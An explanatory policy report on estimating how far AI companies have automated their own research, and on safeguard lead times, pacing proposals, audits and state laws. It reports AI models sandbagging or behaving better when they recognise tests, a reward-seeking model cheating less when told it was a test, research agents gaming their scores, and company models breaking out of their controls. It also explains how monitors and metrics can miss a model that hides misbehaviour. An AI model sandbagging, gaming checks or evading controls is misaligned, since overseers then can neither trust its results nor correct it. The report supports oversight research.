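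Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, to replace the saturated ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as a collection of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The model has to find the root cause of each one. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, which keeps the test difficult. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

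A score 22 points below that mark is better evidence that the model lacks the capability than the February survey was. But the mark is Anthropic's own estimate, and the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much. CoBench also covers problems with known answers, so if a later model reached 85%, Anthropic would still have to show whether the model could choose which problems to work on.

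Mowshowitz reports that many of the developer's engineers had come to think AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. The faults they described in the AI seemed to him no worse than those of an actual junior employee.

METR had asked for evidence that AI research is a good early proxy for other fields. In August, Anthropic looked at several of them. One person it interviewed about robotics estimated that AI had sped up research in that field by 10%. In biotechnology, AI had little effect on the development cycle because physical work still slowed it down. Mowshowitz summarises the findings for energy, computer chips, weapons and other fields as mostly "too early". These findings support using AI research as an early proxy, but a single interview is weak evidence about robotics as a whole.

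### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second part of Anthropic's threshold, besides replacing the staff, was a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The public and private versions of the report gave different impressions of how close this was. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

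METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If such an estimate is typically off by 0.3 in either direction, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believed it had probably overestimated, which would lower that chance, but not to near zero.

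METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" also covers a speed-up of 1.2, which would give governments and other companies much more time to prepare. About six weeks later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. That was also compatible with the private estimate, but even less informative about how close the company was to its threshold.

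In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. The policy's wording supports this view, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic put itself at just under a doubling and had better models on the way, so it had some reason to expect to reach one. After METR published its findings, Cotra gave her own opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it declared that it had met it.

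### How the risk can be low after a warning

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, which is consistent with treating the threshold as an early warning. Mowshowitz quotes the company as most concerned about AI research that accelerates itself until effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that would be about three to ten years of progress in one. A company progressing twice as fast as before hasn't reached that point, and its researchers may still be doing the work that AI can't.

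How much warning a doubling provides depends on the normal pace. If that pace is ninefold a year, double speed means an 81-fold increase in a year, well short of a thousandfold. At the 35-fold pace in Anthropic's March 2025 policy, it means about 1,200-fold, which is within the range Anthropic fears. A one-off doubling would still differ from the situation Anthropic fears because it wouldn't cause further acceleration. Anthropic could make its verdict much easier to interpret by publishing the baseline it uses.

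Anthropic has a reasonable case for some of what it did. Its public statement matched its central estimate, and it believed the true figure was probably lower. It also voluntarily gave METR the private version, and METR agreed with its overall verdict. Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the report's arguments, credits the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

Anthropic says it redacted details because they could help competitors. This reason makes more sense for the underlying data than for the choice of words. A competitor could learn something from a breakdown of where Anthropic's gains came from, but very little about how to speed up its research from reading "about 2" instead of "not yet 2".

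### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in November, so it can no longer argue that the model falls below its lower threshold. Its case for releasing the model now has to depend on safeguards. OpenAI can still argue that Astra is below Critical, the higher threshold. Its internal records offer some support for this, since its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help in October. But that figure may not reflect what Astra can do, and OpenAI's system card has no separate section on testing for Critical self-improvement.

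Google DeepMind still uses an argument from incapability for both of its levels, and lists Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither. Because the acceleration level has no numerical threshold, readers can't tell how close the model came to reaching it.

These judgments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also narrower than Anthropic's because they apply to particular models. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. Readers can't tell from a rating published with a public release whether the company's researchers are already using a stronger model.

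METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the nearest thing to a common assessment. It examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies could run outside their developers' control, so it doesn't show which company is closest to automating its research.

### When a model recognises a test

All these verdicts assume that a model's behaviour in tests shows what it can do and how it behaves elsewhere. That assumption could fail if the model recognises when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It might then behave better than usual, which would hide bad intentions, or perform below its ability (sandbagging), which would hide dangerous abilities.

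Even a modest chance of sandbagging weakens an argument from incapability. In the earlier example, the model's failure on a test cut the chance that it had a dangerous ability from 10% to about 0.6%. If one capable model in five would fail on purpose, the same result cuts it only to 2.6%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that hides its ability on one would probably hide it on the others.

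An experiment in Anthropic's August report shows that a model can look more honest simply because the purpose of a test is clear. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, including cheating. As Mowshowitz recounts, this model cheated significantly less on one set of coding tasks when Anthropic described them as a test for cheating. In its written reasoning, the model often explained that the test was meant to look for honest work. The same description made little difference to the model before this training. Anthropic created the problem deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary models.

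A model may notice a test without mentioning it. For its February report, Anthropic examined a version of Claude it had trained to refuse fewer requests. Developers need such versions to test dangerous abilities, because a refusal can look like an inability. The modified model mentioned tests less often than the ordinary one, but Anthropic thought both recognised them at a similar rate, which it called low but not trivial. It found no clear evidence of sandbagging, though it acknowledged this is hard to test for directly in many fields.

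### What evaluators look for

One check is to read the reasoning a model writes while working on a problem. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had another AI system review this text for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that sandbagging was unlikely and caught many cases of cheating. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed some models' reasoning to grading during training, which may teach a model to leave out reasoning that would lower its grade.

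Evaluators can also compare a model's results with what its size and training would predict. Anthropic would investigate a model whose scores on potentially dangerous tasks peaked early in the final stage of training and then slowly fell for no obvious reason. More training usually makes a model better, so a gradual decline could mean the model had learned to hold back. A model that underperformed from the start would be harder to catch this way.

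Outsiders need the developer's help to make such comparisons. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions to check whether anything had made the results misleading. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers about the model and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It could also run its own tests for ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. Scores on many different tasks make selective underperformance easier to spot, because a model that does well at general programming but oddly badly at AI research would stand out. But METR still has to trust that the developer's answers are complete and accurate.

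Safeguards don't remove the need for these checks. In August, Anthropic broke down the risk from misaligned models into three factors:

expected harm = chance of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

If a model has a 2% chance of being secretly misaligned and safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.2% of the worst case. Mowshowitz objects that safeguards are also likely to miss misalignment that has escaped every test. If they prevented only 20% of the harm in those cases, the expected harm would be eight times as high. Anthropic partly allows for this by considering safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely. Axios reports that Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

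Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Mowshowitz points out that the evidence against hidden abilities comes largely from tests, and a model with those abilities might be able to distort the results.

Research skill is probably harder to hide than most dangerous abilities, because developers train models to be good at it and then use them for research every day. An engineer would soon notice if a model that failed a debugging test kept fixing her training runs. Good research judgment would be easier to conceal, because users might never know that a model suggested a mediocre experiment when it could have suggested an excellent one.

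## Safeguards and pacing decisions that depend on automation estimates

A low-risk assessment covers a developer's current models. Safeguards for its later models may take a year or more to build, so the developer has to start on them while the risk is still low. To know when to start, it needs to estimate how fast AI is improving, and that rate depends partly on how much of the research AI does.

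### How far ahead to start

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, so the developer has to start at least 12 months before its models become dangerous. If automation doubles the pace of progress, models improve as much in those 12 months as they would have in 24 at the old pace. The developer then has to start when its models are twice as far from dangerous capabilities and look much less threatening.

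Gaps between tests add to the problem. A model can cross an alarm level the day after one round of tests, and nobody will know until the next round. So the developer needs

head start = (build time + time between tests) × pace of progress

where the pace is a multiple of the old one. The table below assumes tests every six months, the longest gap Anthropic plans between risk reports, and effective compute that grows ninefold in a normal year.

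| Pace of progress | Progress between tests | Progress during the build | Head start needed | Alarm level, in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 27 times below the danger |
| 1.3 times | 7.8 months | 15.6 months | 23.4 months | 73 times below |
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 729 times below |
| 3 times | 18 months | 36 months | 54 months | About 20,000 times below |

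METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That range does little to narrow down the alarm level. A developer that planned for 1.3 when the actual figure was 2 could have less than six months left for work that takes 12. One that planned for 3 when the actual figure was 1.3 would pay for safeguards long before it needed them.

At double pace, testing every month would cut the head start from 36 months to 26, but even constant testing couldn't cut it below 24. The pace may also rise during the year-long build. If it climbed steadily from double to four times the old pace, models would gain about 36 months of progress in that year.

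### Two thresholds from a 2025 workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If AI progress doubled in speed, that period would contain more than four years of progress at the earlier rate. Preparation that began when the paper was published in April 2025 would finish after April 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's researchers at some point in 2027.

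The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. A group of international scientists had already called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but it was unclear what would count as approval. The participants agreed on two thresholds and on the safeguards developers should have in place before reaching each one.

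A company reaches the "automation" threshold when giving up AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, the threshold is an uplift of 2, meaning that agents double the output. For example, if 100 engineers with agents do the work of 200 without them, laying off 50 engineers would halve the output, and so would taking away the agents. The threshold would be lower if losing half the staff reduced output by less than half, as it might in a large team that spends a lot of time coordinating. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5, so the company has probably crossed this threshold.

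AI agents cross the "acceleration" threshold if they could quickly, for example within a year, improve themselves or other AI enough that the improved AI could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to make these improvements with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this threshold, and they propose no specific way to measure it.

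Before the automation threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute. Before the acceleration threshold, they should tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and be able to stop people or AI systems from stealing their software. These safeguards are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

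### When developers need each safeguard, and what it costs

The need for monitoring depends on how much work agents do, so agent hours are the right measure here, even though they are a poor guide to research progress. At OpenAI's August rate of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, a research staff of 1,000 would generate about 24,800 hours of agent activity a day. If an automatic monitor flagged 1% of that activity and a person could check an hour of it in six minutes, the company would need about three full-time reviewers. With ten times as many agents, it would need 31.

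OpenAI strengthened its monitoring only after its models' break-out in July 2026, the kind of misuse that Clymer and colleagues had wanted developers to be able to catch. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Building these controls earlier would also have taken time and money, but OpenAI could have chosen when to spend them.

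Human approval of key research decisions becomes important when agents start making those decisions well enough for staff to defer to them. As AI improves, approvals also take away a larger share of the speedup it provides. Suppose approvals take 5% of the time the research would have needed without AI. They would reduce a 2x speedup to about 1.8x, and a 20x speedup to 10x. The pressure to drop human approval will therefore be greatest when AI is doing nearly all the research.

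OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. Beyond human approval, Clymer and colleagues want staff to understand how the company develops its models, and not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Engineers who no longer read the code would find it hard to meet these expectations.

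A developer can also assess a new model before its own staff start using it. This decision depends on a forecast of how much the model will speed up research and how much damage it could do from inside the company. The delay may set research back less than it seems, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If that model gives them an uplift of 2 and the new one would give 2.4, a four-week assessment loses them less than a week's work at the new rate. They lose much more when the new model is much more capable, but the assessment is also much more necessary then.

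When Clymer and colleagues were writing, the American and British government institutes tested models only before public release. Anthropic's risk reports now include internal models too, but a report can come out after staff have started using the model it covers.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, takes the longest. Someone who steals a model today needs skilled researchers to improve it, but would not need them if AI agents could do that research. The relevant estimate is therefore how far a stolen model could improve with little human help. Clymer and colleagues expect protection against the most capable attackers to take years and to go far beyond what leading companies did in 2025. Anthropic strengthened its protection that year, but IFP was still asking the US government in August 2026 to establish agreed security guidelines for model weights.

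Security also makes research less convenient. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because it showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, so researchers had mostly switched to models with fewer restrictions. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%.

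### Pacing as a way to gain time

A developer that starts work on a safeguard too late can either proceed without it or slow down until it is ready. Suppose a danger is 12 months away at the old pace of progress, but progress has since doubled in speed. The danger will now arrive in six months, so a safeguard that takes 12 months to build will be ready in time only if the developer halves its pace.

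*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted society to have the option to gain more time.

The letter doesn't specify what pacing would involve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean controlling when companies in a given country, or worldwide, develop AI above a specified level of capability. IFP proposes a more flexible version, which starts by identifying the automated research activities that could cause severe harm and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand attacks.

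How much this would slow research depends on what the company moves. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, moving half of both would halve the research effort, while moving half of the compute alone would reduce it by only 27%. To halve the effort without moving any staff, the company would have to move 79% of its compute. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that restricting one model may do little if researchers can use the same chips to improve another, so a pacing rule has to cover how those chips are used afterwards.

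IFP's version could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. It would also require good estimates, because a threshold such as "twice the old pace" would be as hard to apply as Anthropic's. IFP leaves the threshold levels to a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would work them out with companies and outside experts.

### What the companies have proposed

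OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development if it can't make a system safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI said it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement by AI that does what people intend. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because safety research may not keep up, the same reason Chan and colleagues gave.

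OpenAI has developed its proposals for the whole industry gradually. Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for AI companies to act together while governments change their incentives, and promises details later. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, took staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that it will be difficult to get every developer to agree. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Companies would need a shared measure of capability to apply such limits, but they currently lack even a shared definition of automated research.

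Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would include risk assessments, outside scrutiny, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it.

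The two slowdowns at OpenAI show how far practice is from these proposals. The company slowed down once because agents broke into its systems and once because a model appeared to be capable of hacking. Neither slowdown was a response to an estimate of automated research crossing a threshold.

### Competition and lost benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is that a country that does so would lose its lead. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with freely downloadable weights trail the best ones by about eight months. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the gap would close in 16 months. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy from and less advanced methods to steal. If that reduced their pace by a quarter, the gap would take 32 months to close.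 Nobody knows how much Chinese companies would slow down, but the effect would be smaller if they relied mainly on their own research.

An international agreement would avoid this problem, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping to it. One possible method is to infer from a data centre's power use what kind of work its chips are doing. Another is to rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results with what the owner reported. Neither is ready, and IFP notes that even by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying the use of AI chips. Until better tools exist, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, which would turn pacing into a pause. Verification is therefore another safeguard that takes a long time to build, so governments would have to start on it well before they decided to use it.

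Slower progress could also delay new medicines and economic growth. Amodei supports pacing but takes this drawback seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Moving resources to applications would reduce the delays, since a lot of the benefit comes from using existing models, but it wouldn't eliminate them, because some cures may need models that don't exist yet.

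Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is in the lead and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed down by the same proportion, the current leader would stay ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits, and Amodei himself proposes legislation. But the government would still rely heavily on the companies for its estimates of automation.

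### Getting AI to build the safeguards

Developers could also keep up by building safeguards faster, perhaps using the same agents that speed up the rest of their research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten alignment failures, cases where a model behaves badly even though it could behave well. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking.

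For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it on a single chip. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

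A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark had closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks as targets, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero overall, so agents had to improve on all of them.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues hid one test per failure from the agents to check that the models hadn't just learned to do well on the target benchmarks. The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden tests. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to most conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents targeted only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

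For a human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Starting agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

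The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to try to get a better score, but none of these attempts was among the reported results.

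The best methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost ability missed these drops because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company would probably want to know about a much smaller loss before changing a product.

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had used the same audit as its target, so the 65% isn't a held-out result.

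### Safety work without a benchmark

Success on a target doesn't guarantee success in a real product. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had closed 97% of a performance gap on the safety problem of how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of its researchers had closed 23%. The Decoder reported that the agents' improvement vanished in production.

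Work that no benchmark can score is harder still. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are most dangerous on tasks people can't judge well, because the researchers' mistakes can go unnoticed.

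So far, the evidence that AI can speed up safety research is much stronger for fixing known problems than for finding unknown ones. Chen and colleagues favour having people write the benchmarks while agents search for solutions, and their results support this approach for failures that researchers already understand. But someone still has to find each new failure and design a good test for it, and AI models did poorly when METR had them design evaluations.

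This limits how much automation can shorten the lead time. If agents did half of a 12-month safeguard project ten times as fast, the project would take 6.6 months, which is not quite enough to offset a doubling in the pace of progress. If they could speed up only a fifth of the work, the project would take 9.8 months.

### Making society harder to hurt

The measures so far try to control AI models or the companies that build them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for much more investment in societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

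They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the timing will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. A model might find a promising drug in days, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them. In their view, critics who rely mainly on slowing AI down and company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle both pay too little attention to those obstacles.

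Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a safeguard at one company protects people only until another company, or anyone with a downloadable model, has the same capabilities. In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to use models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare.

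Resilience measures help regardless of who builds a dangerous model, and they don't require an accurate estimate of how much research AI has automated. IFP's suggestions include using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, spending $80 million a year on early detection of new diseases, and stockpiling respirators. These would be useful against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics even if AI research never sped up. With better defences, AI could also become more capable before pacing was necessary.

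Slow institutions are a problem for this strategy too. If hospitals and governments take years to adopt AI, they may take just as long to adopt defences against it, while attackers can act without waiting for approval. IFP thinks AI is likely to help biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can provide, while defenders also need factories and equipment. Patched software and stocks of respirators would also do little to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the training of its successor.

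Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes alignment as well as resilience, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their disagreement with supporters of pacing is partly about priorities, and IFP's plan would use some of the resources freed by pacing to build resilience.

IFP proposes a three-year national effort to repair vulnerable software, but also estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would double about seven times before the effort ended, so the programme would need its resources early enough to fix the most exposed software in the first few months.

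## Public metrics, outside audits and legal duties

Governments rely mostly on what AI companies tell them to decide when to build defences or slow research down. The most useful evidence is often the hardest to publish because it would also help competitors. For example, if a company revealed that it had moved a third of its chips from training models to running research agents, this would show officials that automation was advancing, but also show competitors that the agents were worth the money.

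*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. For the most sensitive ones, it suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide figures. Combining the figures protects trade secrets but can hide the company that matters most. If four companies are progressing 1.1 times as fast as before and a fifth twice as fast, the average is only 1.28 times.

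### Extent, progress and oversight

The metrics cover how far companies have automated AI R&D, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people oversee the work. They separately measure how much oversight is needed, how much a company has the capacity for, and how much it achieves.

Suppose 200 of the code changes that agents write each week need careful human review. The staff have time to review 150 but review only 100, so the oversight gap (the amount needed minus the amount achieved) is 100. The company could halve the gap if its current staff reviewed all 150 changes they have time for. To close the rest, it would need more reviewers, better tools or agents that make fewer mistakes.

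### What companies could count, and how they could distort it

One metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort the activity on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. A shift from coding to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation. But a company could understate automation by counting time spent directing agents as coding. Employees may also object to the monitoring, and the software can't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home.

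Another metric is compute's share of R&D spending. A company that spends $3 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on salaries and other costs has a share of 75%. If it triples its compute spending and its other costs stay the same, the share rises to 90%. This could mean that agents are doing more of the work, but more expensive chips or one very large training run would also raise it. A breakdown of how the company uses its compute would help distinguish these explanations, because automation should increase the amount used to run models internally. A company could hide some of this by recording its research agents as a product expense, though using standard tax definitions of R&D would make that harder.

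Chan and colleagues also want a short survey whenever a company makes a major decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The survey would cover whether AI produced the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. More AI involvement would suggest that agents were taking over judgment tasks. But the answers would be subjective, and researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI.

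To measure oversight more directly, a company could take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, then record who reviewed each one and what faults were found later. A rise in serious faults found after the code was in use would probably mean the oversight gap was growing. However, the easiest way for the company to lower its recorded fault rate is to check less carefully. If 10% of the work is faulty and checks catch half of the faults, the recorded rate is 5%. If the company cuts back until checks catch only a fifth, the rate drops to 2%, although the work is no better.

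Counts of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment or hide its misbehaviour, have the same problem. Companies can partly correct for it with another of the proposed metrics, the share of planted attempts that their monitoring catches. If monitoring catches 40% of planted attempts and 20 real ones, the true number of real attempts may be about 50. If better monitoring later catches 80% of planted attempts and 40 real ones, the estimate is still 50, even though the count has doubled. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may not be true of a model trying to avoid detection.

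Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important change. If choosing a research direction were the last task that only people could do, automating it would barely alter the figures but could speed up progress enormously. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that is selling shares may instead have an incentive to overstate it. Someone outside the company therefore has to check the figures.

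### Three kinds of outside check

| | Review of a published report | Deep access with redaction | Audit required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic | Illinois, from 2028 |
| What the outsider sees | The report and anything else the company volunteers | Staff and internal records, as far as the company agrees | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted |
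| What it can establish | Whether the published evidence supports the conclusion | Roughly how fast progress is and why | Whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework |
| Who usually pays | The reviewer | The reviewer, though Anthropic supplied free tokens | The company |
| When the company can redact | Before the review | Before the findings come out | Before the state or the public sees the findings |

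A reviewer working from a published report can spot a bad argument, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey, but not a result that the company left out. Deep access reduces that problem for the investigators but not for their readers, and the company can decline to invite the investigators back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems, and asks what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

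Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to do so on its premises, without taking notes or making copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They can request access, but that access is also subject to redactions. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who sees the full evidence.

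A bigger limitation is that the auditor only has to judge whether the company "substantially complied" with the law and has good internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure for deciding whether AI progress had doubled, without judging whether progress had actually doubled. An audit would be much more useful for safety planning if the law required a few standard measurements for the auditor to check.

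Governments could also do the checking themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for mandatory testing before release. The paper argues that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But under the proposal, the federal testing centre couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would have little effect.

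### What the law covers now

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws. Their strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The laws cover "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

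The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Illinois act, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
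| Covers internal use of models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names automated AI R&D? | No | No | No |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

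All three laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that each company sets its own policy on using them.

The internal-use summaries are the closest thing to a legal duty to report on automated research. They go to a state office in confidence and cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so their value depends on what the company decided to assess. A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for submitting them, but a New York developer needs the state office's agreement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut its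 maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

Doubling the pace of AI research isn't a critical safety incident under any of these laws. The break-out of OpenAI's models in July 2026 comes closer to being one. But unless the harm was catastrophic or someone was hurt, OpenAI would have to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

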